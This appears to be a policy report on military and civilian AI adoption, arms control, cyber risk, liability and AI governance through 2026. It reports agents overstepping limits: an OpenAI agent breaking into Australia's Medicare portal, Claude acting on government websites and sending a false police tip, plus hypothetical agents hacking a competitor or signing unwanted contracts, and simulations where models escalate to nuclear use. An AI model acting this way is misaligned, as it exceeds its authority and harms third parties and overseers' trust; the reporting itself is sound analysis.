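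On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and conflicts with a California court's ruling on a parallel designation. The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The exclusion stands unless the full court rules otherwise.

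There are practical arguments on both sides. A force can't safely plan around a tool whose supplier may object to a lawful use in the middle of a war. But Anthropic's two restrictions had not kept Claude out of Maven, so the Pentagon gave up a model it was already using in order to remove limits on what it might do later.

Replacing a model can be disruptive once people have built their work around it. An intelligence official cited by Steckler said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The official's figures don't show whether the extra targets were correct. If the figures are roughly right, removing Claude without a good substitute would undo most of the increase. Even with a substitute, staff would have to rebuild connections and repeat tests.

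OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded, and both faced criticism and resignations. Because these other suppliers were available, the dispute may have delayed particular uses more than military adoption as a whole. In the longer term, it could speed up or slow adoption, because some companies will drop their restrictions to keep the Pentagon's business and others may decide the business isn't worth the risk.

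Trump's June memorandum is meant to prevent a repeat. It directs agencies to buy from several vendors and to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Buying from several vendors gives the Pentagon alternatives, but the approval requirement could also delay the quick updates for staff that the memorandum calls for.

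### Military and civilian adoption compared

An armed force can hand out AI tools for office work faster than most of the economy, because one order covers everybody, but it is less likely to turn them into savings. Plumb and Horowitz say AI could draft a contract in hours instead of weeks, but the draft still needs the same approvals, and the Pentagon won't lose customers to a competitor if it keeps all those approvals.

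In intelligence and planning, peacetime forces will probably trail the leading banks and software firms, which have fewer closed networks and can measure results in money. War can put the armed forces ahead. Commanders in Iran used AI to process targets at a pace few hospitals or insurers would allow for decisions about individual people, before anyone had published evidence that the AI was accurate.

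Small drones have already spread faster in Ukraine than comparable machines have in civilian life. If a drone costs $1,000 and has a 15% chance of reaching its target, a military spends about $6,700 for each one that gets there. Adding a $300 guidance module that raises the chance to 75% cuts this to about $1,700. When a drone fails, the military loses little more than its purchase price. Waymo's driverless cars, by contrast, carry passengers, stay on roads the company has validated and still need help from remote staff.

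Large autonomous aircraft are similar to self-driving cars in this respect. Even an air force in a hurry has reason to spend years testing them, because they are too expensive to lose in large numbers and may have to fly beside piloted jets.

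## How would rapid military adoption change international security?

The most immediate danger from rapid military adoption of AI is that a government acts too quickly on bad information, or attacks because it fears falling behind. A lasting shift in power between countries would probably take longer, because it depends on how widely each country uses AI. It could come sooner if AI running in a few data centres could disable a rival's defences.

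### Inventing AI first or using it most widely

People who expect a decisive lead argue that the country with the best AI will use it to speed up its AI research and extend its lead. It could then develop cyberattacks, weapons or intelligence that its rivals can't counter, and impose its terms before they catch up. Small differences in timing could matter a lot, because on METR's latest trend, a country one year ahead has agents with a time horizon ten times as long as its rivals'.

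The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology raises productivity in many industries, which over decades gives a country a larger economy that can support stronger armed forces. The countries that gain most train many ordinary engineers to apply the technology, even if somebody else invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power, which Ding attributes largely to its wide use of machine tools. Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where computing spread more widely.

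A late start can matter less than slow diffusion. Suppose one country starts at 1% adoption today and follows the logistic curve used earlier with a *k* of 0.3. Another starts at 1% two years later with a *k* of 0.5. The first country reaches 50% in about 15 years and the second in about 11, including the two-year delay.

Ding's cases unfolded over decades, though, while a war can end in weeks. Some military technologies also work without spreading through an economy. The United States needed only a few atomic bombs in 1945, and a powerful cyber weapon might need only one data centre.

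Even so, a large lead doesn't guarantee control over a rival. The American nuclear monopoly lasted until 1949 but did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. Today's main rivals can also retaliate with nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and an AI-assisted attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. The odds may be better if the chances are linked, since a new way of finding submarines could expose a whole fleet at once. But the attacker would have to risk its own cities on a method it had never tried in war.

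Ding's argument is therefore the better guide as long as nuclear forces can survive an attack and people do most of the work of adopting AI. If agents come to do most of that work, the country that invents the best agents may also be able to spread them fastest.

### Less time to notice a mistake

AI can make a crisis more dangerous by leaving people less time to catch errors. If one side can find targets and plan strikes in minutes, the other may fear losing its forces unless it responds just as fast. Its commanders then have a reason to rely on machine advice without checking it, and a false warning could lead to an attack.

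In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the warning. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and an officer with less time or more faith in the system might have passed the warning on.

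*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But people can keep formal control while giving up most of their influence. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that leaders may come to follow an AI's advice with little thought. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese-flagged ship shows how such advice can start a confrontation even when no nuclear decision is involved.

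Leaders may also give up control deliberately. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government that wants its threats believed would then have a reason to reduce human control, which would also make an accident harder to stop.

Fear of falling behind can do damage even when it is mistaken. Around 1960, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviets had only a handful, but the fear added to pressure for a large American build-up. Estimates of a rival's AI may be even less accurate, because satellites can photograph missile sites but cannot measure a model's abilities.

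AI could also give leaders more time. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If software cuts the time needed to confirm a warning from ten minutes to two, a leader has 28 minutes left to decide instead of 20. A government can more safely use those extra minutes for further checks when it expects its forces to survive an attack. If it doesn't, it may use the faster software to launch sooner.

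### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't observe a real nuclear crisis with AI advisers, so they simulate one. Rivera and colleagues ran 150 simulations with five models available in 2023, ten for each model in each of three scenarios. In each simulation, copies of a single model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack.

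All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over a whole simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that training can greatly change how a model behaves in a crisis, so results from one generation of models may not apply to the next.

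Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

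GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, while its win rate against other models rose from 0% to 75%. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme than the player had chosen.

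The game's scoring rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that made concessions would usually lose, so the lack of concessions may only reflect the scoring. Real leaders also have to consider their cities, their allies and their own survival.

Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of running a game, and found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8% to 23% of the time, but no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

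Repetition explains part of the difference from Payne's 95%. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must come from the rules, the scenarios, the models or the way one nuclear action provokes another. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

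For a military staff, the most useful finding is that the models' answers often changed when a question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the answer might change. This matters even if the scenarios are unrealistic, because an adviser whose recommendation changes for no reason is unreliable in any scenario.

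Small changes to the question also changed the models' answers. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time on average when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had nine models decide the last round of a fictional crisis and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some of these models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

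These rates don't predict what a government would do. Several models in Touchent's tests refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and its users could ask for an option that wasn't on the tests' list. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to the same questions, so they can't say whether the models are more aggressive than experts. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

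### Finding flaws and fixing them

In cyber conflict, the same agent can help an attacker break into a system or help the system's owner repair it. After finding a flaw, the owner still needs somebody to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. Publishing the patch may reveal the flaw to attackers, so users who take longer to install it become easier targets.

If agents help attackers learn to exploit software flaws faster, attackers gain an advantage unless patching speeds up as well. Suppose users patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. An attacker who needs 30 days to learn how to exploit the flaw will find half of the machines still unpatched, while one who needs a single day will find 98% unpatched. If agents also let users patch half of the remaining machines every day, the faster attacker will find only 50% unpatched.

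The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that organisations were racing to fix flaws that AI had found, and that the fixes could themselves cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) to such rushed patching. Armed forces face a harder choice than most firms, because a ship's crew can't safely restart its combat system during a battle.

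AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. If a state is hoarding a flaw in its rival's systems, and the rival has a 10% chance of finding it each month, the flaw stays secret for ten months on average. If agents raise that chance to 50%, it stays secret for two. Faster discovery makes the rival safer in the long run, but it also gives the state a reason to use the flaw before the rival finds it, which could make a crisis worse.

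The harm from a cryptographic weakness depends heavily on when someone finds it. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and no systems needed patching because nobody had deployed it.

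Weaknesses in systems already in use are much more serious. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the current American standards but expected the attack to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*). That week American officials urged a faster switch to new encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Record, December 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*).

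New encryption can't protect messages that a rival has already recorded. If a foreign intelligence agency stored encrypted diplomatic cables in 2020 and learns to read them in 2030, replacing the encryption in 2027 won't protect those cables. Governments therefore have to replace their encryption years before anyone can break it.

Secrecy offers only limited protection. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay in one country (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). A government that keeps a weakness secret to spy on others leaves its own citizens exposed if a rival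 finds the same weakness.

Cyberattacks may matter less in war than these discoveries suggest. Russia disrupted the Viasat satellite network on the day it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Ukraine restored its communications and kept fighting. Agents could make attacks more frequent and widespread, but an attacker would still need troops or missiles to exploit the confusion before the victim recovered.

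### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may try to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that the threat of such action could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a country tries to build AI that could dominate others or escape control, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They argue that countries that expect this will hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

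For the threat of sabotage to work, rivals must be able to see how far a project has got, tell it apart from ordinary commercial AI and seriously damage it. The target must also see any sabotage as a limited response, or war may follow. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to state in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities and allow some form of inspection.

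Past sabotage has delayed nuclear programmes but rarely ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but similarly argues that it would slow AI progress without permanently stopping it. The paper also warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If countries protected their AI projects well against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the paper calls that situation dangerously unstable. Better security, which most people want for other reasons, could therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

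The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival reaches a threshold that may be invisible from outside, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an obvious attack. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, was unsure how to interpret some of the evidence it saw at the company. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less.

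Suppose one in ten suspicious projects is close to a decisive lead, and an intelligence agency flags 80% of those but also 20% of the others. Only 31% of its warnings would be correct. If a government attacked every flagged project, more than two-thirds of its targets would not be close to a decisive lead.

A short delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate or make AI safer. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about how frightened governments might behave than as a reliable source of stability.

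### What states agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each binding only the states that join it. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called the convention's November conference in Geneva "the clearest path available" to binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

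The UN arms conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties told a group of government experts to write an international text in 2027 and 2028, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The most detailed account of the final document, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, notes that the experts' instructions never use the word "negotiate".

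The result was a compromise between proposals that were far apart. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the fastest proposal (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer made another (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

| Proposal or decision | Planned text | Deadline | Days of talks |
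|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted in November | Legal status undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The decision commits states to more talks but doesn't require any of them to give up a weapon. The conference also endorsed "elements" that the experts had agreed on in September. These call for responsible human command, limits on the targets, area and duration of an operation, and a way to shut a weapon down where feasible. They also state that people can't transfer responsibility to a machine. The ICRC had welcomed a draft of the elements in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But the experts never agreed on what to prohibit, and the ICRC still wants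 bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users can't predict.

Most countries wanted to go further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations. The experts must also agree on their 2028 report by consensus, so the same governments can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

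Even a strict protocol might not affect most of the AI agents that armed forces are adopting. The elements don't cover a weapon if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. An agent that only recommends targets would therefore probably fall outside the rules, as would targeting software such as Maven.

### Why agents are harder to count than missiles

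New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Such a treaty was possible because missile silos, submarines and bombers are large, expensive and slow to build, so a country couldn't quickly double its missile force unnoticed.

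A country could double its number of military agents overnight if it had enough chips. Suppose its data centres run ten million agents for civilian customers. Moving 1% of that capacity to the defence ministry would add 100,000 military agents without any change that a satellite could see, such as a new building. Inspectors could count the chips, but a limit on chips low enough to restrict military agents would also restrict hospitals and banks.

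Inspectors can count the physical parts of autonomous weapons, but the parts may not reveal what the weapons can do. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other after the inspectors leave. To check the software properly, inspectors would need to see how the drone recognises targets, which its owner would want to hide because an enemy could use the information to fool the drone.

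States could still agree on rules of conduct, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and investigate suspected violations. But the accused government's own records would often hold the best evidence. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system.

The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which now has 111 parties, is a more encouraging precedent because it banned a weapon before anyone used it in war. But armed forces had little to lose by giving up blinding lasers, whereas many now see autonomous drones as essential.

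## Can governments and other institutions adapt in time?

Governments can send people money within weeks, but they usually need years to redesign a tax or write a new kind of law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models first applied in August 2025, 52 months later. If agents' time horizons double every seven months, they would grow about 170-fold over those 52 months. Whether institutions can adapt in time depends on how fast agents spread and whether governments prepare before they are sure they need to.

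### Taxes and income support

Most governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that US taxes took more than 25% of labour income but only about 5% of the return on software and equipment. When automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, tax revenue tends to fall just as more people need support. The US labour share is already at a record low, and payroll taxes alone supply about a third of federal revenue.

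Suppose a country has ten million workers who earn $60,000 each, and owners of capital who earn another $400 billion. A 30% tax on wages and a 15% tax on capital income raise $240 billion. Agents then replace one million workers, output stays the same, and the $60 billion those workers earned goes to the owners. Revenue falls by $9 billion. If the government pays each displaced worker $20,000 a year, its budget is $29 billion worse off, or 12% of its original revenue.

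Economic growth could close the gap, but it would have to be fast. If all the extra income goes to owners, the economy must grow by 19%, which takes nine years at 2% a year. If agents displace the workers within three years, growth must exceed 6% a year to keep up.

The government could instead raise the tax on capital income from 15% to about 21%, or the tax on wages from 30% to about 35%. A higher wage tax would make people even more expensive relative to agents. A higher capital tax could discourage investment, which the remaining workers need to stay productive. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated in 2024 that the large US business tax cuts of 2017 raised corporate investment by about 11%, so taxes have a moderate effect on investment.

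More than two-thirds of the shortfall in the example comes from benefits, so getting people back to work would help more than changing the tax on machines. Wage insurance encourages this by replacing part of the lost pay when someone takes a worse-paid job. A US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade gave workers aged 50 and over half of their lost pay, up to $10,000 over two years. In a 2024 study, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. They found that eligible workers got jobs sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the programme paid for itself. But wage insurance can't create jobs where there are none, and it would become very expensive if pay fell everywhere. Congress let the programme stop accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

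The evidence on retraining is mixed. Hyman (2018) found that workers who trained through the same trade programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of courses that prepare low-paid workers for particular industries, and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. Those courses were small and screened their applicants, so the gains may not hold for millions of people. Fast progress in AI could also make a course in office skills out of date before it ends. If agents' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 100-fold during a two-year course.

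Shared ownership would give everyone some of the income from capital. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce employment, though it increased part-time work. A payment large enough to live on would need a far larger fund. Giving every American adult $10,000 a year from a fund that earns 4% would take about $67 trillion, roughly the value of the entire US stock market in late 2025. A government could build such a fund over decades, but not in the three years of a fast transition.

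In an emergency, governments tend to use cruder tools. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. It chose a flat amount partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each worker's former wage. As a result, about two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. Repairing those systems would be useful however fast AI spreads.

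### Who is liable when an agent acts?

Suppose a manager tells the billing company's AI agent to cut costs, and it signs a two-year contract with a supplier nobody wanted. If a clerk had signed the contract, a court would ask whether the clerk had, or appeared to have, the authority to do so. The clerk's job title and the customs of the trade would help the court decide, but they help much less when an AI agent is acting on an instruction as broad as "cut costs".

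Suppose the agent breaks into a competitor's database to compare prices. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. The billing company could say it never expected a break-in, and the developer could blame the company's instructions, so the competitor might recover nothing.

Hadfield and Koh consider two solutions. A law could let an agent make contracts only if a registered person or company accepts liability for everything it does. This would give the owner a strong reason to supervise the agent, but it could also punish owners for behaviour they had no technical means of controlling. Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, so that people could sue it and a court could seize its assets. But an owner could limit its own losses by giving the agent very little money. If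 an agent with $50,000 causes $1 million of damage, its victims could recover at most 5% of their losses from it.

Registration looks better for now, because it leaves a known party to sue. The law would probably still have to divide liability between the user, who chooses the task, and the developer, who knows most about how the model behaves.

Either solution requires a way to identify agents. Hadfield and Koh compare this with the ways states have identified people and companies. Chinese rulers imposed surnames more than 2,000 years ago partly so that they could tax people, and today a company has to register before it can sue. AI agents have no comparable system. A firm can run 10,000 copies of an agent, or delete one and start another under a new name, so a register would have to link every copy to its operator.

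Good records would let people avoid agents that have broken contracts. Hadfield and Koh cite research by Harry Pei showing that cooperation among long-lived traders breaks down if they can manipulate their records, so someone other than the operator should keep a copy of an agent's logs. But if records are permanent, one accidental breach could shut a useful agent out of the market for good.

Regulators can crash-test a car without knowing how the manufacturer designed it, but Hadfield and Koh argue that evaluating a leading AI model also requires access to its training data and methods, which developers keep secret.

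### The 2026 incidents

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released in parliament. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

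| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| From the prime minister's office to public disclosure | 4 days |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

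OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 96 days. It found the breach only when its security team reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then emailed an inbox for public tips, and agency staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later.

A legal deadline for reporting would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the 29 days between discovery and reporting would have shrunk to three, but the 54 days before discovery would have stayed the same. To shorten those, developers have to monitor agents while they run or restrict their internet access.

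Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a similar problem, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) describes a case in July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

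By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). That number doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it also depends on how hard the company looks for cases.

Outside inspectors would make the companies' reports easier to trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In October Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Inspectors who test only released products would have missed the Medicare breach, because it happened while OpenAI was training an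 internal model.

### Governments that need fewer people

Governments have often had to listen to people because they depended on them for taxes, work and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could erode human influence over the economy and the state without any AI seizing power or a sudden breakthrough. A firm with no workers doesn't have to fear a strike, and a government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to worry about other taxpayers. Each decision to replace people with AI may look sensible, and firms that refuse may lose to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe.

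Soldiers can help stop a coup by disobeying orders. In August 1991, Soviet commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons would carry out such an order unless someone had designed them to refuse it.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since they can fund themselves without taxing most of their people, though they still need human soldiers and officials. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer needs much tax from its citizens.

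*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But people who are losing their jobs can vote for limits on AI, and unrest or a financial crisis could interrupt its development. People can also have political power without working or fighting, as pensioners do because they vote in large numbers.

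These are good replies as long as elections decide who governs. But pensioners' votes count partly because officials, judges and soldiers enforce the results. If AI did those jobs, whoever controlled it could ignore an election more easily. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping people in positions where they can refuse an illegal order, and preventing any one leader or company from controlling all the AI the state uses.

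### Slowing AI down or preparing for it

The AI Futures Project wants to slow the development of the most capable AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to ensure the safety of an AI that can replace their researchers, and that China could probably steal the method for training such an AI.

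*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's longer plan, describes a deal under which the United States, China and other countries would delay superintelligence until 2040. They would make all AI research public so that each country could see what the others were doing, and dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders. Each side could destroy the others' computing power if the deal failed. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (July 2026) stressed that the plan was a recommendation and not a prediction.

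The plan's schedule already looks too slow by the group's own forecasts. In the scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, but Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. This makes domestic rules more important, because one country can adopt them without waiting for others. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that American limits would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

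Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on reforming institutions and on resilience, which means making society better able to withstand AI's harms. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object when protecting the status quo becomes the goal. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend mainly on controlling who has them or on making each model behave well.

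| | Slow or pause development | Build resilience and reform institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | AI could replace the best researchers in 2027 | Capabilities will improve quickly, but AI can't yet do open-ended research |
| Diffusion | Matters less, because the worst danger can arise inside an AI company | Sets the pace of most effects on society |
| Cost of being wrong | People wait longer for useful technology | Institutions have too little time to keep control |

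The second mistake would be much harder to reverse, which is a good reason to prepare a pause even for those who doubt the 2027 forecast. That doesn't settle whether to start one now, because a badly designed pause could leave the least careful developers ahead, and nobody has yet shown that governments could verify an international one.

Several measures make sense on either view. Incident reporting and independent inspectors would provide the transparency the AI Futures Project wants and the evidence Kapoor and colleagues want about whether AI can automate research. Faster patching and better security would limit damage from AI however fast it develops. Income support that expands automatically when unemployment rises costs little if mass displacement never happens.

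Governments could also agree in advance on a test result that would trigger a pause, such as AI matching expert researchers on open-ended projects. People who doubt that AI will soon pass such a test would give up little by agreeing. The hard part would be designing a test whose results companies couldn't game or hide.

### What governments had done by December 2026

AI companies asked for a slower pace before governments required one. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei suggested first banning obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agreeing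 on tests before release, and then setting a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. But the companies kept releasing stronger models, and ABC News listed competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

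Some American states have already passed laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law mostly defines such incidents by physical harm or catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one in Australia would probably not count. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

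Australia is closer to having rules designed for agents. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review also called for options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the government also plans a new regulator, outside evaluation of models, and security requirements during development as well as after release. Those requirements could help with the 54 days that a reporting deadline would not have affected, but the government doesn't expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

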